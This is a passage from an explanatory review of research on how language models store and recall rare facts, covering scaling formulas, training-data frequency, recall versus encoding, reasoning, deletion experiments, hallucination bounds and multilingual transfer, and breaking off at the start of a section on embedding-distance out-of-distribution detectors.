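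The two groups disagreed about how steeply accuracy rises with model size, but both expected models of a practical size to stay poor at rare facts. Going from 6 billion to 175 billion parameters is about one and a half tenfold steps, so a rise of four points is nearly 3 points per step. The sampling error on 4,000 questions is about one point either way, so the overall rise is real, although the difference between 15% and 16% may not be. Even at 3 points per tenfold step, a model would have to be absurdly large to reach high accuracy.

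Differences between the tests could have made the PopQA line flatter. Mallen and colleagues suggested that the earlier test sets mostly concern popular entities. A question with 50 relevant documents may ask for an obscure fact about a famous person, while the subjects of the 4,000 PopQA questions are themselves obscure. GPT-3, the largest model, may also have scored lower because its prompts contained no solved examples.

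Guessing probably matters too. Suppose each model correctly guesses 13% of the answers it doesn't know. Scores of 15%, 16% and 19% would then mean that the three models know about 2%, 3% and 7% of the facts, so knowledge would have roughly tripled while accuracy rose by only four points. Ambiguous names also limit the score that any model can reach in the tail, because PopQA's templates insert a bare name. A larger model that has learned more about the famous *Choke* is no more likely to name the author of an obscure work with the same title.

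### A formula for size and frequency

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted one formula to both variables. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups, each running from broad to narrow. One group covers health, infectious disease, malaria prevention and insecticide-treated bed nets for malaria. An automated service called SourceVerify searched for each reference in scholarly indexes and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. Matching fields raised the reference's score and contradictory ones lowered it. The reference's quality, from 0 to 1, was this score multiplied by a rating of its relevance to the topic.

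The service agreed with human reviewers on 94% of 301 ratings, and all 17 disagreements concerned real papers that it had failed to confirm. Matthew Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the team left his ratings out of this check.

The formula is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

*P* is the model's parameter count in billions, the only unit in which the published values give sensible results. *S* is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public index of scholarly literature. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and is steepest where that value is 0.5. The constants α and β set how much size and frequency matter, and γ shifts the whole curve.

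Smith and colleagues fitted the constants to 3,661 references from 16 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token and range in size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They obtained α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. The fit has an R² of 0.60 across 384 combinations of model and topic. Size alone accounts for 42% of the variance, and topic frequency adds another 18%.

The malaria topics show how a larger model can make up for a smaller literature. OpenAlex has 13,463 works on malaria prevention and 1,331 on bed nets, almost exactly a tenth as many. For a model with 70 billion parameters on malaria prevention, the sum in the brackets is 2.73 + 1.90 − 5.19 = −0.56, which gives a quality of 0.36. For bed nets, the middle term falls to 1.44 and the quality to 0.26. By this formula, the model needs about twice as many parameters (10^(0.46/1.48)) to get back to 0.36, and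 the same is true for every tenfold drop in a topic's literature.

The formula comes from treating recall as a problem of signal and noise. A model stores far more facts than it has dimensions (the numbers in its internal vectors), so it stores them along overlapping directions, an arrangement known as *superposition*. Reading out one fact therefore brings in some interference from the others. Two random directions in a space of *N* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*N*, which is 0.1 for 100 dimensions and 0.01 for 10,000. The model can recall a fact if the fact's signal, which grows with the number of mentions in training, is stronger than this interference. With a hundred times as many usable dimensions, the model could recall facts whose signal is ten times weaker.

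Smith and colleagues assume that signal grows as a power of frequency, usable dimensions as a power of parameter count, and the frequency of a topic's facts as a power of *S*. They cannot test these assumptions separately, because the fit gives only their combined effect. They chose the S-shaped curve for convenience, since it keeps quality between 0 and 1. The data are consistent with their account, but another mechanism could produce the same curve.

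The table below shows how the shape of the curve affects the gap between common and rare topics. It gives the expected quality, calculated from the fitted constants, for climate change (1.2 million works) and for school dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works). The differences were calculated before rounding.

| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
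| 1 billion | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 4 trillion | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| 33 trillion | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

As models grow, the accuracy gap between common and rare topics widens until around 200 billion parameters, then narrows. All the models that Mallen and colleagues tested were on the widening side. Between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 0.17 on the common topic but only 0.03 on the rare one, which resembles the nearly flat line they found for unpopular subjects. A straight line fitted to this part of the curve would also overestimate the model size needed for high accuracy. But PopQA covers different facts, and the last two rows are extrapolated well past the largest model in the fit.

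DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, lies beyond that range and offers a partial check. The formula predicts that it would score 0.91 on climate change, a common topic, and 0.56 on rural school dropout, a rare one. It scored 0.90 and 0.43, so it came close to the prediction only on the common topic, although each score comes from at most ten references. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the rare topic would take about 50 trillion parameters. Their published constants give about 33 trillion, which is still more than 20 times the size of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

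### What the topic count leaves out

*S* is only a proxy for frequency in the training text. It counts the works on a topic, while the test measures whether a model can name particular works. The model needs to name only ten papers, and a topic with a million gives it more to choose from. It will probably list the ones it recalls most reliably, so a high score doesn't mean that it knows most of the literature.

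This also affects the estimate that doubling the parameters offsets a tenfold drop in *S*. New papers on a topic often introduce new facts instead of repeating old ones, so the frequency of an individual fact probably grows more slowly than *S*. If it grew only with the square root of *S*, a tenfold drop in a fact's frequency would correspond to a hundredfold drop in *S*, which would take about four times the parameters to offset.

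Citation counts are a closer measure of how often the training text mentions a particular paper. Smith and colleagues looked up citation counts for the references that models recalled correctly. The median was 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size roughly halved the median. Larger models therefore recall less famous papers, but a paper with 800 citations is not obscure. The true medians are probably somewhat lower, because the checks failed to match about a tenth of the papers, and most of those are presumably little known.

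### Newer models of the same size

Parameter count and topic frequency leave 40% of the variance unexplained, and much of that seems to come from differences in training. The table shows the average quality that Smith and colleagues measured for some of their 38 models.

| Model | Parameters | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.61 |
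| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (base) | 405 billion | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | undisclosed | 0.81 |

Newer models don't necessarily recall more. Llama 3.3 70B scored well below its predecessor of the same size, and GPT-5.4 scored the same as GPT-5. Qwen3 8B scored 0.05 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, though they have the same number of parameters. Qwen3 8B mostly made up references using a small set of common surnames, and it produced a first author called Smith for all 24 topics.

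The DeepSeek models are *mixtures of experts*, which divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters per token. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a study of 93 open models, the total number of parameters predicted the factual accuracy of mixtures of experts better than the number of active ones did, with an R² of 0.67 compared with 0.41. This makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts, including those that stay idle for most tokens. A developer can therefore add storage for rare facts without a proportional increase in the computation for each answer. But such a model does not match a dense one with the same total, as the mixtures that Smith and colleagues tested fell below their curve for dense models.

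Across all 93 models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points of accuracy (R² = 0.91). So the steady rise that Kandpal and colleagues saw in BLOOM continues in later and larger models, at least for factual questions overall.

Tests that separate rare from common entities show that stronger models do better on both. In the study by Braslavski and colleagues, GPT-5 had the highest share of supported claims at every level of entity popularity. The two small open models scored about twice as high on frequent entities as on rare ones, a larger ratio than GPT-5's. The lengths they gave for little-known rivers were off by 63% and 80% on average, compared with 17% for GPT-5.

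A model that recalls more facts can also make more errors. In *Beyond Questions*, DeepSeek V3.2 produced 35% of the reference facts about the least popular entities, compared with 9% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. But only 37% of DeepSeek's claims about these entities were correct, compared with 46% of Llama's. DeepSeek V3.2 still did better on popular entities than on the least popular ones, producing 47% of the reference facts, with 48% of its claims correct.

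### Adding the specificity of a fact

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, avoided the proxy problem by counting entities in the models' own training corpora. They argued that the co-occurrence count does not measure how specific the link between two entities is. For example, Nvidia's headquarters should be easier to learn than Apple's, because "Apple" appears in many unrelated contexts.

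Their measure starts from three proportions: *P*(*s*), the share of documents that contain the subject, *P*(*o*), the share that contain the object, and *P*(*s*, *o*), the share that contain both. These combine into

*I*(*s*, *o*) = *P*(*s*, *o*) × log₂[*P*(*s*, *o*) / (*P*(*s*) *P*(*o*))].

The ratio in the square brackets compares how often the two entities share a document with how often they would by chance. In an invented corpus of a million documents, two pairs of entities each share 100 documents. In the first pair, the subject appears in 200 documents and the object in 1,000, so they would share 0.2 documents by chance. In the second pair, the subject appears in 20,000 and the object in 4,000, so they would share 80 by chance. The co-occurrence counts are equal, but *I* is about 28 times as high for the first pair.

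Jiang and colleagues take the logarithm of *I* and rescale it to between 0 and 1, which gives a score they call MI, for mutual information. They then add the model's parameter count Φ to get size-dependent mutual information, or SMI:

SMI = MI^(1 + 1/log₂ Φ).

They tested the scores on 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, including three they trained themselves. For each of 12,671 triples, they wrote the question in 20 ways and sampled 20 answers to each. They then grouped triples with similar scores and, for each model, fitted a straight line to the groups' average accuracy. For Pythia-12B, the R² was 0.602 with the co-occurrence count, 0.853 with MI and 0.856 with SMI.

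Most of the improvement comes from specificity, and the size term adds almost nothing. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, going from 1 billion to 176 billion parameters raises SMI only from 0.489 to 0.491. Each model also has its own fitted line, which absorbs any difference in overall accuracy between a small model and a large one. SMI therefore predicts which facts a given model will get right, but unlike the formula of Smith and colleagues, it cannot show how much a larger model would help.

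The high R² also depends on averaging. For single triples, using MI instead of the co-occurrence count reduced the mean squared error for Pythia-12B by only 14%, and slightly increased it for some of the smallest models.

Even for the facts with the highest SMI, the fitted accuracy was only 53% for BLOOM-176B and 63% for the best of Jiang and colleagues' own models, which has 13 billion parameters. They take this as evidence of an upper limit on what pretraining alone can achieve, which seems too strong. The largest of the four models they compared had the lowest ceiling, so a lack of parameters can't be the cause. The models also had to complete sentences such as "The hometown of [name] is" without any solved examples, and an answer counted as wrong if it didn't contain the expected entity. The models had probably stored some of the facts they failed to produce in this setting.

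### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their study to separate these two kinds of failure. Their encoding test gives the model a context like the one in which it was first trained on the fact. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the prompt gives the start of the Wikipedia article, including the names of three founding members, and stops just before the name of the bassist, Bobby Paterson. A second version ends with a question about the bassist instead of an unfinished sentence. A model that passes either version counts as having encoded the fact. The recall test uses the four questions described in the previous section, which ask for the bassist or the band without supplying the article.

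By this measure, Calderon and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the 2,150 facts. Without reasoning first, the models failed to recall 26% to 34% of them.

In Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, adding parameters increased what the models stored much faster than it improved their access to it. The 1-billion-parameter model failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter model. Over the same range, facts that a model had encoded but could not recall became a larger share of the errors. At their peak, these made up 40% of all facts without reasoning and 33% with it.

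The recall rates in the previous section imply that Gemini 3 Pro had not stored about 5% of the facts from the least viewed pages, and had stored another 35% but failed to recall them. Most of its failures on these facts were therefore failures of recall rather than storage. In an August 2026 blog post, Calderon and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck for frontier models is shifting from acquiring knowledge to using it.

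However, the test for recall is stricter than the test for encoding, which inflates the apparent problem with recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passes all of four tasks. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two for 99% of facts, but all four for only 66%.

The rule also widens the recall gap between popular and rare facts and narrows the encoding gap. Under the same assumption of independence, Gemini 3 Pro's recall rates of 85% and 63% correspond to 96% and 89% on single questions, a gap of 7 points instead of 22. Its encoding rates of 99.5% and 94.5% would correspond to 93% and 77% on single tasks, a gap of 16 points instead of 5. This calculation exaggerates the distortion, because a model tends to get all the questions about a fact right or all of them wrong. But part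 of the contrast between a small encoding gap and a large recall gap comes from the scoring, and average scores on single questions for the two groups would show how much.

A long passage from the article may also help a model infer an answer it never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but they relied on another language model to judge which facts were guessable. Testing the models on articles written after their training ended would show how often they can infer the answer from the context alone.

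Some evidence for stored but inaccessible facts does not depend on the strict rule. Models were generally worse at naming the subject when given the object than the other way round. GPT-5 recalled 83% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. When four options were given, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. The link between the two entities was evidently available in both directions, and the difficulty was in producing the name unaided.

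These results largely overturn the pessimism of 2022 for facts that have a place in Wikipedia. Models of the size that Kandpal et al. and Mallen et al. tested probably did lack most rare facts, as the smaller Gemma models still do. But their expectation that models of a practical size would not fix this looks wrong for the least viewed Wikipedia pages. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because Google and OpenAI do not disclose the sizes of these models, and training data and methods have also changed since 2022. More parameters may explain only part of it.

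The results are much weaker evidence about the rarest facts, such as those that appear in only three documents on the whole web, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, all from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 0.43 on rural school dropout suggests that large models still fail on rare facts, but that test does not show whether the missing references were never stored or were stored but not recalled.

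### Reasoning before answering

A model may recall more of the facts it has encoded if it writes out intermediate text, usually called *thinking* or reasoning, before answering, as many recent models can. With thinking, Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts rose from 63% to 83% for rare facts and from 85% to 96% for popular ones. If unencoded facts count as failures, it could then answer about 79% of all rare facts and 95% of all popular ones, and the gap between the two groups shrank from 24 points to about 17.

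Thinking helps with these questions even though they need no chain of deductions. Calderon and colleagues counted how many of eight answers to each question were correct. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, thinking made correct answers more consistent, so the gains can't come simply from more varied answers giving the model more chances to be right. Thinking also helped mostly with stored facts. It recovered between 40% and 65% of the encoded facts that these models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of those they had not encoded. Thinking most likely helps because writing down related details, such as a band's city and early history, recreates some of the context in which the model learned the fact.

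Thinking did not help every model. Google did not train the Gemma 3 models to think, and the three larger versions answered less consistently when prompted to reason step by step. In the reference test, thinking did not reliably help even models trained for it. Smith and colleagues found that it lowered the quality of Qwen3's references from 0.23 to 0.17 at 14 billion parameters and from 0.29 to 0.21 at 32 billion, but raised it from 0.05 to 0.11 at 8 billion. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.63, compared with 0.75 for DeepSeek V3, which is the same size. Extra reasoning helps less in this test than with questions that have a single answer, perhaps because listing ten papers on a topic gives a model no particular fact to search for and many chances to invent one.

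## Does frequency cause the accuracy, and how does repetition fix a fact in a model?

The link between frequency and accuracy does not by itself show that repetition teaches a model facts. Questions about rare entities might be harder, for example because their wording is confusing or their answers are disputed. A model would then do badly on them no matter how much text it was trained on. Kandpal and colleagues tested this explanation by checking how well people answer the same questions, and then by training a model on a corpus after deleting the relevant documents.

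### Are rare questions simply harder?

Kandpal and colleagues measured human accuracy on some questions in Natural Questions, which five annotators had each tried to answer using the background text. They held out one annotator at a time and scored that person's answers against those of the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the trend in models. Kandpal and colleagues suggest this is because questions about rare entities are more likely to ask for a simple fact, and because the Wikipedia articles on those entities are shorter, which makes the answer easier to find.

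This makes it unlikely that rare questions are more confusing or have more disputed answers. But the annotators only had to find the answer in a text, whereas a closed-book model has to remember it, and an unusual name may be hard to memorise even if it is easy to copy.

Kandpal and colleagues also gave the GPT-Neo models prompts that included a 300-word passage containing the answer. The models became far more accurate, especially on rare questions, and their accuracy now fell as the number of relevant pretraining documents rose, as it did for people. The models can therefore understand the rare questions and write the answers, but they fail when the answer has to come from their parameters. Rare facts may still be harder to memorise from the same amount of text, and testing that requires changing the training data.

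### Training a model without the relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on one pass through C4. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, with each group covering a tenfold range, and chose 100 questions from each group. They deleted every document relevant to those questions and trained a second model on the rest of the corpus.

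The second model did much worse on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both models did badly and the difference was small. Both models got the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the drop. This is strong evidence that, for well-documented facts, the documents cause the accuracy.

The deletions removed about 30% of C4, mostly documents for the most common pairs. A hundred questions with 100,000 relevant documents each could require deleting up to ten million documents, while a hundred with ten each require at most a thousand. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training lowers accuracy on those questions too. Training a third model after deleting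 a random 30% of the corpus would have measured this effect. It is probably small, because by the rough formula for BLOOM-176B, losing 30% of a question's relevant documents lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points.

The deletions also removed documents that mention both entities without stating the fact. The second model was therefore trained on less text about those entities in general, and the experiment cannot show how much of the drop this caused.

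The small difference for rare questions is hard to interpret because a model that answers almost none of them correctly has little accuracy to lose, and a hundred questions per range is too few to detect a small effect. If accuracy fell from 10% to 7%, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, so chance could easily produce a change of that size. The experiment therefore shows that a model learns more from thousands of relevant documents than from none, but not whether it learns anything from ten. It also doesn't show how accuracy changes between ten documents and a thousand, because Kandpal and colleagues deleted every relevant document for each question.

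### When a frequent companion replaces the answer

Documents that mention two entities together can raise accuracy even if the model has not learned the fact that connects them. A model might associate Dante with Florence so strongly that it outputs Florence whenever a question about him asks for a city. It would then name his birthplace correctly but also give Florence as the place he died, when he died in Ravenna.

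Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated how much models rely on this shortcut. They tested 32 models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, which fill in a blank in a sentence instead of continuing it. For each subject, they counted how many sentences in the training text also contained each possible object. For example, Paris appears with France in 31,535 sentences and with Germany in 3,042. They compared how often a model chose the object that appeared most often with the subject and how often it chose the next most frequent one, adjusting for the size of the counts.

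A model that knows the facts will also choose the answer that often appears with the subject whenever that answer is correct. To separate knowledge from reliance on co-occurrence, Elazar and colleagues added sentences that call for the same type of answer but probably a different one. For example, they replaced "is located in" with "is located next to the border with". A model that always gave the true answer would show an effect of only 0.2 percentage points on this test.

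BERT-base was 18.5 points more likely to choose an object if it was the one that appeared most often with the subject. This effect averaged 17.8 points across 25 BERT models with different random starting points, but was only 5.8 points in RoBERTa-base. Untrained models with random parameters showed almost no effect. In the 25 BERT models, the effect also varied by relation, from about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals to 2 points for places of birth and close to zero for occupations.

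Elazar and colleagues did not re-train any model on a corpus with altered counts. Their estimate depends on a causal diagram and would be biased if the diagram omitted something that affected both the counts and the model's choices. The models are also small by current standards.

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) found a similar tendency in models that write text from left to right. The models often chose a word that frequently appeared with the subject in the training data over the correct answer. For example, a model might name Toronto as the capital of Canada instead of Ottawa. The bias remained in larger models and after further training on facts.

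Even when a model uses this shortcut, its training text determines the answer, so the shortcut doesn't support the idea that rare questions are simply harder. But a high score on well-documented facts can overstate how many of them the model has learned, because in most tests the word that often appears with the subject is also the right answer. To distinguish learned facts from the shortcut, a test needs questions like the one about Dante's death, where that word is wrong.

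### How exposures add up

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked how models learned individual facts. To get facts that could not already be in the training data, they had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They took partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, resumed training on the original data and inserted the passages into some batches. Forty passages appeared ten times in identical form, another 40 appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and the other 40 appeared only once. The repeated passages were inserted every 100 training steps.

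At each step, Chang and colleagues measured the log probability that the model gave to the last words of a test sentence, such as "Zorgon's leadership" in a sentence about political reform on Mars. Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some paraphrased it, and others required the model to combine several statements from the passage.

The log probability rose after the model trained on a passage and peaked within a few dozen steps. The peak was delayed because the optimizer spreads the effect of each batch over several updates. The log probability then fell as the model trained on other text. If the passage appeared again before the gain had disappeared, the next rise began from a higher level. The model learned a fact through many small gains, each partly lost before the next.

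An invented example shows why the interval between exposures matters. A model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on the right answer, and each exposure multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which adds 1 to their natural logarithm. By the next exposure, a share *r* of the total gain remains. After *n* exposures, the gain is

1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ⁻¹,

which can never exceed 1/(1 − *r*). For a common fact, *r* might be 0.9. The limit is then 10, which corresponds to a probability of 96%. For a rarer fact that returns after a longer interval, *r* might be 0.8. The limit is then 5, and the probability never rises above 13%, however long the training continues.

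In the experiment, the share of the gain that remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak after the last exposure. A model therefore loses about as much between 100 and 200 steps after the peak as between 500 and 1,000. Because such a line reaches zero after a finite number of steps, Chang and colleagues infer that there is a *learnability threshold*, an interval between exposures beyond which a fact never accumulates.

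They present the threshold as a hypothesis, and it depends on the shape of the curve. They call the decay a power law, but the line they fitted is logarithmic. Under a power law, the gain would approach zero without reaching it, so some would always remain. But a sharp threshold isn't needed to explain failures on rare facts. In the invented example, the model never learns the rarer fact even though it retains 80% of the gain over each interval.

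The experiment also repeated its facts much more often than rare facts appear in a corpus. Each batch held about 4 million tokens, so 100 steps covered about 420 million. A fact repeated every 100 steps would appear almost 5,000 times in a corpus of 2 trillion tokens. A fact that appeared only ten times would return about once every 48,000 steps, but Chang and colleagues followed their facts for only about a thousand steps after the last exposure. Applying their results to truly rare facts is therefore an extrapolation. They also measured probabilities rather than answers, and a fact can become much more probable while a wrong answer remains the most likely.

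The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but a model gained no more per exposure after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. This suggests that a larger corpus helps mainly because more facts appear in it often enough to be learned, not because the model learns faster. When Chang and colleagues cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, each exposure had a larger effect at first, but the model forgot faster.

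Identical copies of a passage also produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, but those gains faded faster. By the end of the run, the gains from copies and paraphrases were similar. A frequency count that treats ten copies of one web page as ten independent exposures may therefore overstate how much they help the model in the long run.

### Learning and forgetting real facts

Gottesman and colleagues could follow real facts through training because they knew which step introduced each passage. They tested their 1-billion-parameter model on PopQA every 20,000 steps. They counted a fact as learned if the model's answer changed from wrong to right from one test to the next, and as forgotten if it changed from right to wrong. They grouped the facts by how many training passages between the two tests mentioned both the subject and the answer.

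Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than a thousand passages, and it learned 8% of those with ten or fewer. It may have guessed some of the rare facts by luck.

The forgetting does not necessarily contradict Chang and colleagues' finding that further exposures add to what remains of earlier ones. A model can only forget facts it has learned, and it has learned more of the frequent ones, so dividing the number of forgotten facts by the number known at the start of each interval would give a fairer comparison. Even so, the model lost some facts during periods when they appeared constantly in its training data, so frequent exposure does not guarantee that a model will retain a fact.

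The way a text refers to an entity may also matter. Among facts with more than a thousand shared passages, those the model got right came more often from passages that named both entities explicitly, rather than using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". A count of all references does not distinguish between these forms. This difference cannot explain success or failure on the rarest facts, because their passages always gave both entities by name.

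Gottesman and colleagues also tested whether a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", could override what the model had learned. After 10,000 training steps, the model repeated the false statement in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on how common the pairs of entities were. After about one pass through the corpus, it did so much less often for facts whose subject and true answer often appeared together, but it still repeated many false statements about rarer pairs. It was also more likely to repeat false statements about facts on which its answers had changed back and forth during training.

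### Regular encoding of frequent relations

Repetition also affects the form in which a model encodes a relation. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether a single formula could lead from the subject of a relation to its object. If *s* is the model's internal vector for a musician and *o* is the vector from which it produces the musician's instrument, the formula is

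*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*.

The matrix *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every musician. When the formula works, the model handles all the subjects in nearly the same way, and the encoding is called *linear*.

Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples for each of about two dozen relations. They used the formula to change one subject's vector to make the model give another subject's answer. For example, they would edit the vector for Miles Davis, who played the trumpet, to make the model answer "guitar". The share of successful edits, which they call *causality*, measures how well the formula captures what the model does.

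Relations whose subjects and objects appeared together more often had higher causality scores. The scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the average co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency and 0.59 for object frequency. Average causality exceeded 0.9 when the count was above 1,097 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), 1,998 for OLMo-7B and 4,447 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, relations that reached these counts early in training already had high scores, so the number of exposures mattered more than the length of training.

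These counts are averages over a whole relation, so they do not mean that a model needs a thousand documents to learn one fact. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although each star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%, so a model can recall rare facts without encoding them linearly. The evidence is also correlational and comes from only three models, and common relations may be simpler for other reasons.

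How well the linear formula works for an object also helps predict how often that object appears in the pretraining data. Merullo and colleagues trained a program to estimate an object's count in OLMo's corpus from how well the formula worked for it, along with the model's answer probabilities and accuracy. They then applied the program to GPT-J without giving it any counts from GPT-J's corpus. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when it used only the probabilities and accuracy. Some estimates were far off, however. The true count for Princess Diana was 27,094, but the program estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

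### Synthetic biographies and storage capacity

Models might also miss rare facts because their parameters can't store any more information. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much a model can store by training small models on biographies of invented people. They chose details such as birthdays, universities and employers at random, so they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. They measured this in *bits*, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A birthday chosen at random from 365 days contains log₂ 365, or about 8.5, bits.

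Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. A billion-parameter model storing only birthdays could hold about 235 million of them after 1,000 exposures each, but only about 118 million after 100.

Cutting exposures by a factor of ten therefore only halves the amount stored. But even 100 exposures is a lot for a fact in the long tail, and we can infer little from this result about facts that appear three times. The main experiments also repeated every biography equally often and included no other text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in a large amount of random material, the models stored much less about the people of interest, and the loss was greater at 100 exposures than at 1,000. A web corpus is closer to this mixture, because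 its rare facts appear among a huge amount of unrelated text.

A model can store a fact and still be unable to use it to answer a question. In Part 3.1 of the same series (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a single fixed biography of each person. The models could reproduce the biographies but usually failed to answer questions about them, even after training on questions and answers about other people. They did much better when the training data contained several differently worded versions of each biography. Varied wording seems to help a model connect a fact with the person instead of with one particular passage, and counts of documents or names do not measure this variety.

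### A limit from facts that appear once

Some errors would remain even if a model remembered everything it read. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower limit on errors about facts that follow no pattern. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended it to answering questions. Both limits depend on the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

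If a corpus contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of a person's birthday, the *singleton rate* is 20%.

We can estimate the chance that a new statement from the same source gives a birthday missing from the corpus by removing one of the 10,000 statements at random and treating it as the new one. There is a 20% chance that it was the only statement of that person's birthday, so the remaining text no longer contains that birthday. About 20% of new statements should therefore give birthdays that the model has never seen. This method is called the *Good–Turing estimate*.

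If the model is asked about each new statement, it will get about 20% wrong even if it remembers every birthday in the corpus. It can only guess the birthdays that aren't in the corpus, and a guess among 365 days is almost always wrong.

The limit allows a model to be right about facts it has seen once. The model could memorise all 2,000 of them without lowering the limit, because the singleton rate is an estimate of how many facts are missing from the corpus.

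The argument assumes that nothing else in the text can reveal the answer, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for the country of a village with a Polish-sounding name. It also assumes that new questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so users who ask mostly about famous people would see fewer errors, and those who ask about obscure people more. Finally, it assumes that the model is approximately *calibrated*, meaning that answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration, but later tuning can change it. A model that always declined to answer would make no errors. The formal limit is slightly below the singleton rate because it allows for poor calibration, lucky guesses and random variation in the sample.

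The limit explains only some of the errors on rare facts. Models also make errors on many facts that appear dozens of times in their training text, because they have not learned them well enough or cannot recall them when asked.

### Facts learned through another language

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found that some facts that are rare in one language reach OLMo-7B through another. Across all 12 languages, the correlation between the log of a fact's frequency and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93 late in training. For each language's 1,197 facts, the study also found the count that best separated those the model got right from those it got wrong.

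In English, the model correctly answered only seven questions about facts below this cutoff, compared with 209 in Arabic (17% of the whole set) and 384 in Catalan (32%). The study attributes most of these successes to transfer from English, and the model's internal vectors provide some support for this. After about 50,000 training steps, the vectors for a question and its English version were closer together for these questions than for rare facts the model got wrong.

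The model probably learned fewer rare facts in this way than the numbers imply. The cutoff for Arabic was 3,485 documents, so some facts below it were not rare. Many of the successes also involved relations that are easy to guess, such as continent and religion. Languages that use the Latin alphabet benefited across more relations, partly because the names look similar. For example, Bulgaria is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish.

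Transfer between languages was also limited. The model's accuracy in English reached about 80% after 50,000 steps, but remained well below that in most other languages on the same questions. An experiment like Kandpal and colleagues' could measure the effect of transfer directly, by deleting the English documents about some of these facts and checking whether a re-trained model still answered questions about them correctly in Arabic or Catalan.

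## How does a detector based on embedding distance work?

A detector based on embedding distance needs only the model and a sample of familiar inputs, whereas a frequency count needs the pretraining corpus. If the embedding of a new input is too far from those of the sample, the detector flags the input as *out-of-distribution*, meaning unlike the sample. Researchers first built these detectors to catch inputs of the wrong kind, such as a photograph of a house number given to a program that sorts pictures of animals and vehicles.

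### The procedure

A typical detector for a language model works as follows:

1. Choose a *reference set* of inputs that the model should handle well, such as 1,000 trivia questions.
2. Run the model on each input and record the hidden states from one layer, which gives one vector per token.
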